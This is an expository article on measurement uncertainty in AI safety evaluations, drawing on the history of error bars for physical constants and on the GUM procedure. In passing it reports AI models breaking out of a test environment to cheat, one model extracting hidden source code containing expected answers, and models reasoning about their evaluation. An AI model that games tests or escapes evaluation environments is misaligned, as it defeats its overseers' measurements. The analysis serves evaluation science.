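# Uncertainty budgets and unrecognized systematic error in AI safety evaluations

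## What a confidence claim in an AI safety evaluation says

An AI safety evaluation consists of one or more tests that developers and outside examiners run on an AI model to find out whether it could cause serious harm. The results often include a score, an interval around the score and a verdict, for instance that the model stays below a level its developer regards as dangerous. Developers use these verdicts to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A verdict's reliability depends on how far the score may be from the true value, which is a question for metrology, the science of measurement. Metrologists list the errors they know about in an uncertainty budget, a table that gives the size of each error, how that size was estimated and its share of the total. The table leaves out unrecognized systematic errors, which push every result in the same direction without the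 evaluators noticing.

A report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains a typical claim. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model has a 50% success rate. METR then projected how far OpenAI's models might advance by April 2026 and deliberately chose a high value from the range of projections, 13 hours 25 minutes. It judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for either of the two dangers it considered: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire computing resources by itself and resist shutdown.

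Much of the width of that interval comes from resampling the tasks, which estimates how much the result would change with a different draw of similar tasks. The 95% is justified only if several other conditions hold. The tasks must resemble the work that matters, the human working times must be right, and the grading must pass good solutions and fail bad ones. The software around the model must let it work near its best, and the model must actually have tried. A failure in any of these moves the estimate, but resampling the tasks does not widen the interval to match.

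### Tests, thresholds and safety cases

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases itself, to accomplish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a range of methods for testing capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Automated tests scored it on virology questions, long design tasks and predicting how RNA sequences behave. For part of this work Anthropic used a version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score whatever its ability.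 Errors that lower the score are the main concern in dangerous-capability evaluations, but other errors raise it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment and, according to CSIS, obtained information that helped them cheat.

A threshold is a level of risk or capability at which a developer must act, usually by adding safeguards. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international conference, developers and regulators often define thresholds through measurable indicators such as evaluation results. Some of the most serious thresholds are defined only in words. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and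 biological weapons, CB-2, concerns a model that could replace the few specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. No test score directly establishes whether a model has reached either threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed a mark that Anthropic had set for notable capability on both of its automated tests relevant to CB-2. The company still concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the threshold, largely because experts found its ideas unoriginal and its judgment poor. A confidence interval around a test score therefore covers the uncertainty in only one of the steps that lead to such a conclusion.

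A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. METR's reasoning about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a similar structure on a smaller scale. METR measured a time horizon, made a projection from it, and then judged where danger begins, using assurances from OpenAI as support. Only the measurement and the projection have numerical uncertainty attached. A safety case that relies on a low score also needs a test that can rule out a danger, and Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that tests in general could not yet do that.

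### Error and uncertainty

Measurement starts with a measurand, the quantity to be measured, defined precisely enough that two people would measure the same thing. "Coding ability" is too loose a definition, and "the share of tasks of this type that this model completes with these tools and this much computing time" is closer. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. Safety adds another difficulty, because researchers turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios and prompts, and then turn the model's answers into numbers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls this a proxy of a proxy.

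Error is the difference between a result and the true value of the measurand. Evaluators can't know it exactly because they don't know the true value. Uncertainty is the spread of values they could reasonably assign to the measurand given what they know. The width of that spread doesn't determine the size of the error, so a result with a narrow interval may still be far from the true value.

Random error varies from one repetition to the next and averages out over many repetitions. A model that attempts the same task several times may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. METR launches six independent runs of every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Systematic error repeats in the same direction and does not shrink when evaluators collect more data. The Mythos 5.1 results contain a possible example. When Anthropic updated the software for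 a virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Chance may account for some or all of this, but any part caused by the software would recur in every run, however many questions the test contained. Anthropic considers the shifts too small to affect its conclusions about risk.

Standard uncertainty is uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. When it is calculated from a sample, it is usually called the standard error. Evaluators multiply it by a coverage factor to get an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value. For 95%, the factor is about 2 if errors follow a normal distribution. Strictly, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, provided that the procedure's assumptions hold. Anthropic and METR both use the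 bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples at random from the existing data, recalculates the result for each, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If some tasks are faulty, each new sample contains them in about the same proportion, and the scoring rule never changes, so a bootstrap interval does not account for bias from faulty tasks or from the scoring rule.

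The choice of scoring rule can greatly change an evaluation's result. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to count cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. All three estimates come from the same runs, and the second and third lie outside the first interval. They differ partly because the three rules measure somewhat different things. Even so, a reader who saw only the first result would have taken 40 hours as a fairly safe upper limit. METR considered none of the numbers robust, but still judged the model to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold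 for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

### Why a larger test does not cure a systematic error

Suppose a developer treats an 85% pass rate on a family of tasks as its danger threshold. Evaluators give the model 400 tasks and it passes 80% of them. The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%, so the evaluators report that the model is below the threshold.

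Now suppose a fault in the grader made it reject the model's correct solutions on 20 of the 400 tasks. The true pass rate is then 85%, exactly at the threshold, and the result has a hidden bias of 5 points. Each total error is the sum of a random part, with standard deviation *s* and an average of zero, and a fixed bias *b*. Squaring this sum and averaging over many repetitions gives *s*² + *b*², because the cross term averages to zero. The typical size of the total error is therefore √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4 points, although the evaluators state 2.

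A bigger test reduces the total error only slightly if the same grader rejects the same share of good solutions. With ten times as many tasks (4,000), the standard error falls to 0.6 points, but the total error falls only to about 5.0 points, a reduction of about 6%.

| Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around a score of 80% | Total error with a 5-point bias (points) | Chance that the interval contains the true 85% |
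|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 72% to 88% | 6.4 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 76% to 84% | 5.4 | 29% |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 79% to 81% | 5.0 | practically zero |

The last column gives the chance that the interval contains the true value, assuming that repeated tests would average 80%. This chance falls as the number of tasks increases. With 100 tasks, the interval is wide enough to contain the true value about three times in four despite the bias. With 4,000, it almost never does, although the evaluators still call it a 95% interval.

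It would help to have ten teams write the new tasks and build their own graders. Each grader would have its own faults, some too strict and some too lenient, so part of the bias would become scatter between teams, which is visible and averages out. Comparing the teams' results would not reveal a fault they all shared.

### Errors with a size, errors without one, and errors nobody has noticed

When evaluators recognize an error and estimate its size, they can correct for it or widen the interval. METR reviewed failed runs from an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that seven tasks were themselves flawed. Removing those tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. In a separate check, counting the model's cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes. Both figures are well inside METR's stated interval. METR kept its original estimate and explained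 that the seven-task correction is one-sided, because reviewing only failed runs can reveal only flaws that had lowered the score.

Other errors are recognized but not quantified. METR's conclusion about the same model relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that no training had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that METR had received any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances, stated that it had not verified them, and assumed they were true. If one were false, the real time horizon could be longer, but the report does not estimate by how much. Similarly, Anthropic's expert testers for Mythos 5.1 mostly worked with an earlier version without safeguards, which the company suspects shows the model's scientific weaknesses more strongly than the released version does. Anthropic wrote that this modestly reduces its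 confidence, but gave no figure. Readers can discount a verdict for such errors, but they have to guess by how much.

Unrecognized errors leave no trace in a report, so every known example is an error that someone later discovered. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its measurements, according to the update log on its time-horizon page. In curve fitting, regularization discourages extreme fitted values. METR obtains each time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, so a mistake at that step can shift the figures for many models at once. Until someone at METR noticed the mistake and could correct it, neither the published time horizons nor their intervals accounted for it.

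Researchers can roughly estimate the size of unnoticed errors across many measurements, though not in a single one. Later and better work sometimes settles the true value, and then anyone can count how often the earlier intervals contained it. If 95% intervals contained the true value only 70% of the time, the earlier teams missed something, and the distance by which the intervals missed gives an idea of how much, even if no one ever learns what it was. Physicists have such records for the constants of nature, where later recommended values repeatedly fell outside the error bars of earlier ones.

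AI evaluators have hardly begun to collect such a record. Song and colleagues note that researchers have only recently studied metrology in connection with AI risk, and Keller and colleagues list how to identify and size sources of uncertainty among the field's open questions. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that metrology already has methods for combining random and systematic error. But using those methods requires a size for every entry in the uncertainty budget. Can we estimate from the record of other sciences how large unrecognized errors tend to be, and would that estimate apply to tests of AI models?

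There are two reasons to expect AI evaluations to do worse than physics. Physicists return to the same constant for decades, whereas a new AI model replaces the old one within months, often before anyone has measured the old one better. A model, unlike an electron, may also recognize a test and respond to it; METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. However, the intervals in AI evaluations can be very wide. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max spans almost a factor of five, so it could still contain the true value despite a missed error that would ruin a precise measurement of a physical constant.

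## How often the error bars on physical constants have failed

In 1929 Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, collected the best measurements of 31 physical constants and recommended a value and an error estimate for each. Several groups repeated this kind of review, which physicists call an adjustment, over the next four decades, and since 1973 an international committee, CODATA, has published the official list. The lists are a good test of stated uncertainty because their compilers tried to allow for every error they knew of.

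### Birge's speed of light and Planck constant

Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, reconstructs how Birge arrived at two of his values. For the speed of light, Birge considered three measurements. Albert Michelson had timed light with a rotating mirror and reported 299,796 ± 4 km/s. Rosa and Dorsey had derived 299,790 ± 10 km/s from electrical measurements, and Jean Mercier 299,700 ± 30 km/s from electric waves along copper wires. Mercier's result disagreed with the other two, and Birge, who suspected uncertainties in the theory behind it, left it out. He then adopted Michelson's figure, because including Rosa and Dorsey's would hardly have changed the average.

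The figures after the ± signs are probable errors, an older measure that gives a 50% interval, so the true error is as likely as not to fall outside it. Multiplying a probable error by about 1.48 gives a standard uncertainty, so Michelson's 4 km/s becomes 5.9. Anyone who reads old probable errors as standard uncertainties will count too many failures. The modern definition of the metre fixes the speed of light at exactly 299,792.458 km/s, so Michelson was off by 3.5 km/s, less than one probable error. Birge was right to distrust Mercier's result, which was off by about 92 km/s, three times its stated error.

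Later recommended values of the speed of light did worse. Birge's 1941 review lowered the value to 299,776 km/s, again with a probable error of 4 km/s. This was about 16 km/s, or four probable errors, below the modern value. CCSP (2008), a draft report by the US Climate Change Science Program, describes a period of about 25 years in which the one-standard-deviation error bars around the recommended value did not reach the modern one.

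Birge's 1929 value for the Planck constant, *h*, which links the energy of light to its frequency, was much further off. Six different methods had given values that agreed well within their stated errors. He averaged them, weighting each by the inverse square of its probable error, and obtained 6.547 ± 0.008 (in units of 10⁻²⁷ erg seconds). The modern value is 6.626, so his was too low by 0.079, which is ten probable errors or nearly seven standard uncertainties. If the errors were normally distributed, the chance of a miss this large would be less than one in ten billion.

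All six methods needed the charge of the electron, *e*, and physicists long regarded Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment as the best source for it. Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Fifteen years later his *e* turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, according to Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*. One of the six methods shows how this mistake carried over into *h*. It used the formula

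*R* = 2π²*e*⁵ / (*h*³*c*²(*e*/*m*)),

where *R* is the Rydberg constant, which physicists find from the wavelengths of light that atoms emit, *c* is the speed of light and *e*/*m* is the electron's charge divided by its mass, which they measured separately. Solving for *h* makes it proportional to *e* to the power 5/3, so an *e* that is 0.6% too low makes *h* about 1.0% too low. Birge's *h* was 1.2% too low. In a second method, which used the voltage that ionizes mercury vapour, *h* is directly proportional to *e* and comes out 0.6% too low. The agreement among the six values gave Birge no warning, because the same wrong input had pulled them all down.

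The recommended value of *h* kept changing by more than its error bars, for instance between 1950 and 1952. Adjusters also kept discarding results that disagreed with the rest, and they did not always choose as well as Birge had with Mercier. Between the 1963 and 1969 adjustments, the inverse of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, moved by more than four combined standard deviations. Taylor (1982), in *Numerical Comparisons of Several Algorithms for Treating Inconsistent Data*, wrote that this happened because the earlier adjusters had discarded the wrong data.

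### Youden's laboratories

W. J. Youden, who advised the US National Bureau of Standards on the design of experiments, compared results from the individual laboratories whose work is combined into recommended values. In *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants* (1961), he observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors. Those estimates usually came from repeating the measurement under controlled conditions, so they reflected only how consistent each laboratory's own results were.

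The best-known illustration of failed error bars comes from a 1968 address, printed in *Technometrics* in 1972. It listed 15 determinations of the astronomical unit, the average distance between the Earth and the Sun, from Simon Newcomb's in 1895 to three from 1961. *Statistics and the Question of Standards* (Stigler, 1996) notes that each value after the first fell outside the limits given for the one before it.

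Some misses are normal in a series like this, because the newer value has an error of its own. If every team had stated its probable error correctly and all the teams were equally precise, each new value would fall outside its predecessor's 50% interval about 63% of the time. Fifteen values allow 14 comparisons, and if these were independent, all 14 would miss about once in 600 such series. If the teams meant their limits to be wider than 50%, 14 misses would be even less likely.

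In *Measurement Error*, a teaching sheet from the University of Waterloo, Cherry redraws this chart together with Youden's chart of 24 measurements of the speed of light. The values span 3.5 km/s, although half of the stated errors are well below 0.5 km/s. Fifteen of the measurements came from the same type of instrument, the Geodimeter, and these alone span the whole range.

The third chart shows one source of such errors. Physicists in Ottawa measured the acceleration due to gravity by timing the fall of a graduated rule in an evacuated tube. With one rule, 32 drops averaged 980.6139 cm/s². With a second rule, calibrated just as carefully, 32 drops averaged 980.6124. The difference is about eight times the standard error implied by the scatter of the drops. With only one rule, the team could not have detected this error from its data.

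A laboratory has many components like the rule, and Youden showed how their errors add up. Ten small errors of equal size, each as likely to raise the result as to lower it, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. In 352 of them, about a third, the total error is at least four times the size of a single one, and in 112, about one in nine, it is at least six times. A second laboratory has its own ten errors, which will push its result in the opposite direction half the time. Two careful teams can therefore end up far apart even though each controls every component well. This arithmetic explains disagreement between teams that judge each component correctly but never add up the effects, but it doesn't cover components that nobody thought of.

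### The surprise index

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff published a study that compared old estimates of physical constants with the best modern values. They scored the old uncertainties with two indices. The surprise index, which should be 2%, is the share of modern values that fall outside the old 98% interval (2.33 standard uncertainties either side of the estimate, for a normal distribution). The interquartile index, which should be 50%, is the share that fall inside the old 50% interval (0.67 standard uncertainties either side). A low interquartile index means that the typical error was larger than stated, whereas a high surprise index can also arise when most errors are as small as stated but a few are very large.

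Later authors report that Henrion and Fischhoff found a surprise index of 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties, or about 21 surprises where there should have been 6. In seven other sets of measurements, the index ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Physicists still did better than most people do in experiments that ask for such ranges directly, where typically 20% to 45% of the true values fall outside the 98% range and 55% to 75% fall outside the central 50% range.

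Agreement among measurements gives little protection against error. Until 1973, six measurements of a parameter describing how certain particle decays break the symmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures has explained the gap.

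### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

The physical constants are a small and unusual sample. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories, plus a small set of measurements of seven constants. Bailey included a quantity only if at least five independent teams had measured it and stated their uncertainties clearly. He kept results that the teams later withdrew or corrected, because each was the best available when published.

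Bailey had no true values to compare with, so he compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs. For two results *x*₁ and *x*₂ with standard uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, the normalized difference is

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²).

The denominator is the standard uncertainty of the difference if the two errors are independent. If one laboratory reports 10.0 ± 0.3 and another 11.0 ± 0.4, the denominator is 0.5 and *z* is 2. If the stated uncertainties are accurate and the errors are normally distributed, *z* should exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs and almost never exceed 5.

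| Data | Measurements (quantities) | *z* above 2 | *z* above 3 | *z* above 5 | 95% of pairs have *z* below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | – | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Stable particles | 3,041 (335) | 9.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| Medicine | 5,580 (310) | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| All particle physics | 8,469 (864) | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 (1,437) | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
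| Physical constants | 320 (7) | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Between laboratories | 14,097 (617) | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |

Moderate disagreements are a few times more common than they should be, and extreme ones are at least ten thousand times more common. In the comparisons between laboratories, one pair in eight disagrees by more than five combined standard uncertainties. These laboratories measured the same samples without knowing the expected answer or one another's results, so they could not have adjusted their results to agree.

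A Student-t distribution fitted all the data best. It resembles the normal bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails, so large errors are more common. A number called ν sets the weight of the tails. Far from the centre, the chance of exceeding a given *z* falls in proportion to 1/*z*^ν, so with ν = 2, doubling *z* cuts the chance to about a quarter. Nuclear physics, with a fitted ν of 2.0, follows this pattern: *z* exceeds 5 for 3.3% of pairs and 10 for 0.9%. In a normal distribution, doubling *z* from 2.5 to 5 cuts the chance by a factor of about 20,000. The fitted ν was 1.6 for the comparisons between laboratories, 1.8 for the constants, 2.8 for particle physics and 3.3 for medicine.

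The fits also give the width of the central part of each distribution, which should be 1. It was between 0.9 and 1.2 for everything in the table except the comparisons between laboratories, where it was 1.6. Researchers in most fields therefore judge their ordinary errors fairly well, and their stated uncertainties fail mainly because of occasional very large errors. Widening every interval by the same modest factor would do little to cover those errors, so it is harder to derive a general allowance from the table.

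The true failure rates may be higher than the table shows, because comparing pairs of measurements cannot reveal an error that all the laboratories share, such as the wrong electron charge behind Birge's six values of *h*. Bailey treats his figures as lower limits. But the row for the constants depends heavily on Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure and supplied 89 of the 320 measurements. Without it, ν rises from 1.8 to 3.2, about the same as in medicine.

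### Why the intervals were too narrow

The best-documented cause is a physical effect that the team had left out or got wrong. Bailey collected cases in which someone eventually found the cause. In 1996 a team at Germany's national metrology institute published a gravitational constant 50 standard deviations from the accepted value, and physicists took eight years to trace the difference to a plausible but false assumption about one device. A Japanese measurement of Avogadro's number was off by about nine standard deviations because of subtle irregularities in the silicon. At the US standards institute, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted measurements of several nuclear half-lives. These cases show that left-out effects cause some failures, but not what share, because many discrepancies are never explained. The same US institute once had an entirely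 new team review a discordant measurement of the Planck constant and still did not find the reason.

Researchers may also stop looking for errors once their result agrees with what they expect. Bailey worked out how this could produce heavy tails. Suppose a team repeats its measurement under several conditions and compares the scatter with its stated uncertainty. The team publishes if the scatter looks right, and if it is too large, searches for the cause and either fixes it or widens the interval. An unknown error much larger than the stated uncertainty usually shows up in this test, but it can escape by chance or because none of the changes affects it. In Bailey's model, the errors that escape follow nearly a Student-t distribution with ν = *N* − 1 + α, where *N* is the number of independent checks and α describes how quickly possible errors become rarer as they get larger. With α = 1,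 the ν of about 2 found in nuclear physics corresponds to only two independent checks. The model fits the data, but nobody has counted the checks the teams actually made.

There is some direct evidence that expectations influence results. In physics, but not in medicine, measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart. Physicists may be steering toward recent results, or they may be using the same methods and so making the same errors. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Unexpected results certainly get more scrutiny. Early claims of strong evidence for faster-than-light neutrinos did not reach publication, but no one has a reason to recheck a wrong result that matches the accepted value.

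Selecting data adds to the problem for recommended values. When adjusters drop a result that clashes with the others, the remaining results agree better and the calculated uncertainty shrinks. Barry Taylor and two colleagues, who carried out the 1969 adjustment, warned that this made their output values look more certain than they were. Taylor later wrote that such overconfidence had been typical of adjustments.

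The evidence that rewards for small uncertainties contribute to these failures is weaker. Youden wrote that laboratories reported small errors partly in the hope that others would give their results more weight. The motive is plausible, because halving the stated error quadruples a result's weight in a weighted average like Birge's. Grégis adds that inclusion in an adjustment can serve as recognition for a research group. Commercial laboratories have a similar reason to look precise to their customers. But neither Youden nor Grégis offers data on whether these incentives changed reported errors.

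Some physicists defended narrow intervals on principle. At a 1970 conference, the astrophysicist Peter Bender proposed that when two results clash, the adjuster should assign a probability to each explanation (the first result is wrong, the second is wrong, or both stated errors are too small) and average over them, which would usually widen the interval. Taylor called expanding the errors "an admission of defeat" because it treated all the data as bad. Cohen and DuMond, two earlier adjusters, had argued that enlarging an error could hide a discrepancy that would have revealed something new about nature. Their argument assumes that a later experiment will expose the mistake before it does much harm. It is less convincing when someone has to act on the number before that experiment, as an AI developer does when it compares a test score with a danger threshold.

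Bailey's data fit poorly with several other explanations. The comparisons between laboratories have the heaviest tails, and 93% of them were less than 16 years old, so old, crude work is not to blame. The constants show that scientists do not measure important quantities more reliably. Publishing only striking results could not produce the extremes either, because if errors were normal, journals would have to reject millions of studies for a single false five-sigma result. If everyone merely understated their uncertainty by the same factor, the distribution of *z* would be wider but would still have the thin tails of a normal curve.

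### Where stated uncertainties have held up

The stable particles have the most accurate error bars in the table, probably because they are easier to study than particles that decay at once. Their paired measurements differ by more than *z* = 1 in 31% of cases, against an expected 32%. But differences beyond *z* = 2 are twice as common as expected, and those beyond *z* = 3 are about 12 times as common. Results from 2000 onward look better, with a ν of 7.6. More than a third of those came from two very similar experiments, which might share their errors, but Bailey found no significant difference between these two and the rest.

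Six leading national laboratories did better still when they compared physical standards such as lengths, masses and electrical units, with a ν of about 10. These laboratories share methods and compare results regularly. But they did far worse in chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, where ν was about 2. Their skill and care evidently didn't carry over to that kind of measurement. Bailey also cautions that it is easier for laboratories to agree than to be right, because a standard method may have a bias that only a new method reveals.

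The error bars on recommended constants have also held up in at least one check. Taylor and Cohen (1990), in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, compared CODATA's 1986 values with newer results that were generally five to seven times more precise. The values had moved by less than twice their 1986 standard uncertainties, so none would count as a surprise on Henrion and Fischhoff's index. But the check came only four years later, and some of the errors in Bailey's collection took longer than that to find.

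Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Fischhoff's *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites work by Murphy and Winkler on forecasters who give a probability of rain. These forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that rain falls on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance. The common explanation is fast feedback, since forecasters make the same kind of judgment every day and learn by the next day whether it rained. In physics, Millikan's error took 15 years to come out, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two jobs differ in many other ways.

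## Building an uncertainty budget

Youden's laboratories stated errors that reflected only how well their own repeated results agreed. For decades metrologists had no common method for including other sources of error. They disagreed mainly about how to combine random errors, which they could estimate from repeated readings, with systematic errors, which they could not. In 1977 the body that oversees the world's measurement standards called for a common procedure, and its staff sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted one, but they disagreed on what it should be. In 1980 experts from 11 laboratories proposed a procedure that became the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, first published in 1993.

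The main text today is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by JCGM, a joint committee of eight international organizations, including the standards body ISO. Calibration and testing laboratories that want accreditation have to evaluate their uncertainty, and most use some version of the procedure in this text. Its two basic rules are that laboratories express every uncertainty as a standard deviation and that they combine all these standard deviations in the same way, whether the underlying error is random or systematic.

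### The measurand and the model

The accuracy a laboratory needs determines how closely it must define the measurand. To measure a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre, it has to specify a temperature and a pressure, because both change the length. It can leave them out if it only needs the length to the nearest millimetre.

A loose definition of the measurand adds uncertainty to the measurement. If the measurand is the thickness of a metal sheet, and the definition doesn't specify where on the sheet, even a perfect instrument would give different answers at different places. The spread of those answers is the smallest uncertainty any measurement of "the thickness" can have, and only a more precise definition can reduce it. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a manual from Britain's accreditation body, makes the same point about the temperature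 of a room, which could mean the temperature at one spot, the average at bench height or the average over a day. Each needs a different method.

The next step is to write a measurement model, a formula or algorithm that turns the input quantities into the result:

*Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ).

For example, a physicist can find the acceleration due to gravity, *g*, by measuring the time *t* that a body takes to fall from rest through a height *h*, and calculating *g* = 2*h*/*t*². This formula is exact only if the body falls in a vacuum and *g* is the same at the top and bottom of the drop. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (OIML, 2020), a later part of the GUM, therefore adds a correction for air friction, which depends on the density of the air and on the body's speed and cross-section.

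A correction belongs in the measurement model even when its best estimate is zero. By convention, the length of a steel gauge block is its length at 20 °C. If the laboratory's thermometer reads exactly 20 °C, the correction for thermal expansion is zero. But the thermometer may be slightly wrong, so the correction is still uncertain, and the laboratory would miss that uncertainty if it left the correction out.

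### Listing the influences

JCGM gives a checklist of common sources of uncertainty, including an incomplete definition of the measurand, unrepresentative samples, inexact reference standards, assumptions built into the method, and variation between repeated readings. Many laboratories also draw a cause-and-effect diagram shaped like a fish skeleton, with the result at the head and a bone for each quantity in the formula. The analyst adds smaller bones for whatever could change each quantity, then does the same for each of those. Going through the procedure step by step often turns up effects that are missing from the formula and need their own bones. If the same effect appears twice, the analyst merges the two entries.

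Even the thermometer in UKAS's manual has several possible sources of error. It may have been slightly wrong when the laboratory calibrated it, and it may have drifted since. Its display rounds to 0.1 °C. The user's hand may warm the sensor, and humidity may affect the electronics. The user can check for some of these errors, for instance by comparing a reading taken from a distance with one taken while holding the thermometer.

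OIML describes this search as one of the most demanding parts of building a model. The analyst has no formula for deciding when the list is complete. JCGM also excludes from the list blunders in recording or analysing data, which a laboratory is supposed to catch by review. The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was an error of this kind, so even a full GUM budget would not have allowed for it.

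### Correcting known biases

When a laboratory knows the direction and size of a bias, it should correct the result. In the earlier example, a faulty grader rejected correct solutions to 20 of 400 tasks, and the model scored 80%. Once the evaluators discover this, they should raise the score to 85% and shift the interval by the same amount, so that it runs from about 81% to 89%.

They could instead leave the score at 80% and add the 5 points to each side of the interval, making it 71% to 89%. JCGM advises against this, and OIML calls it "scientifically unsound". The wider interval is centred on a score the evaluators know is wrong, and they have good reason to reject most of the values in its lower half.

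A correction is also uncertain. If the evaluators may have misjudged a few of the 20 solutions, the true correction could be 4 or 6 points, and the budget needs an entry for that uncertainty. For many other effects, a laboratory cannot even tell which way they shift the result. It makes no correction for such an effect, but still includes it in the model with a value of zero (or one, if the effect multiplies the result) and an uncertainty around that value.

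### Type A and Type B evaluation

The next step is to estimate the size of each remaining uncertainty. A Type A evaluation does this using statistics on repeated observations. If *n* independent readings have a standard deviation *s*, the standard uncertainty of their average is *s*/√*n*. UKAS gives an example with five thermometer readings: 23.0, 23.4, 23.1, 23.6 and 22.9 °C. Their average is 23.2 °C and their standard deviation is 0.29 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the average is 0.29/√5 = 0.13 °C.

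Each reading has to repeat the whole procedure. If the procedure includes setting an instrument to zero, the operator should do that before every reading. Otherwise any error in the zero is the same each time and does not show up in the scatter of the readings.

A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, earlier data or expert judgment. The analyst first converts each piece of information, whatever its form, into a standard deviation. The examples in the table are JCGM's.

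| What the laboratory knows | Conversion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stated multiple of the standard deviation | Divide by the multiple | ±240 µg at three standard deviations gives 80 µg |
| A 99% interval | Divide the half-width by 2.58 | ±129 µΩ gives 50 µΩ |
| A range with a fifty-fifty chance of being right | Multiply the half-width by 1.48 | ±0.04 mm gives 0.06 mm |
| Outer limits, with every value between them equally likely | Divide the half-width by √3 | ±4 °C gives 2.3 °C |
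| Outer limits, with values near the middle more likely (triangular distribution) | Divide the half-width by √6 | ±4 °C gives 1.6 °C |

The conversion by √3 is the one to use when the analyst has only a bare range. If the error can be anywhere between −*a* and +*a* with equal probability, its distribution is a rectangle of width 2*a* and height 1/(2*a*). The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the average squared distance from the centre:

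∫ *x*²/(2*a*) d*x* from −*a* to +*a* = *a*²/3.

The standard uncertainty is therefore *a*/√3, or about 0.58*a*.

An error that can go in only one direction needs both a correction and an entry in the budget. For example, a chemist who adds a reagent until an indicator changes colour always adds slightly too much. If the excess lies between zero and *C*, with every value equally likely, the chemist should subtract the average excess, *C*/2, and enter a standard uncertainty of *C*/√12, which is the half-width *C*/2 divided by √3.

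These conversions assume the limits are correct. A rectangular distribution assigns zero probability to values outside its limits, yet people often set such limits too narrowly, as in the experiments that Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed. JCGM recommends collecting more data whenever an entry based only on limits makes up a large part of the total uncertainty.

In Type B evaluation, an analyst who thinks a constant offset may exist uses a probability distribution to describe how plausible its various sizes are, and the standard deviation of that distribution goes into the budget like any other. Traditional statisticians objected on principle that an unknown but constant offset does not vary, so it has no probability distribution and should not be combined with the scatter of repeated readings. JCGM answers that probability can also express a degree of belief. Leaving the offset out of the calculation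 amounts to treating it as zero.

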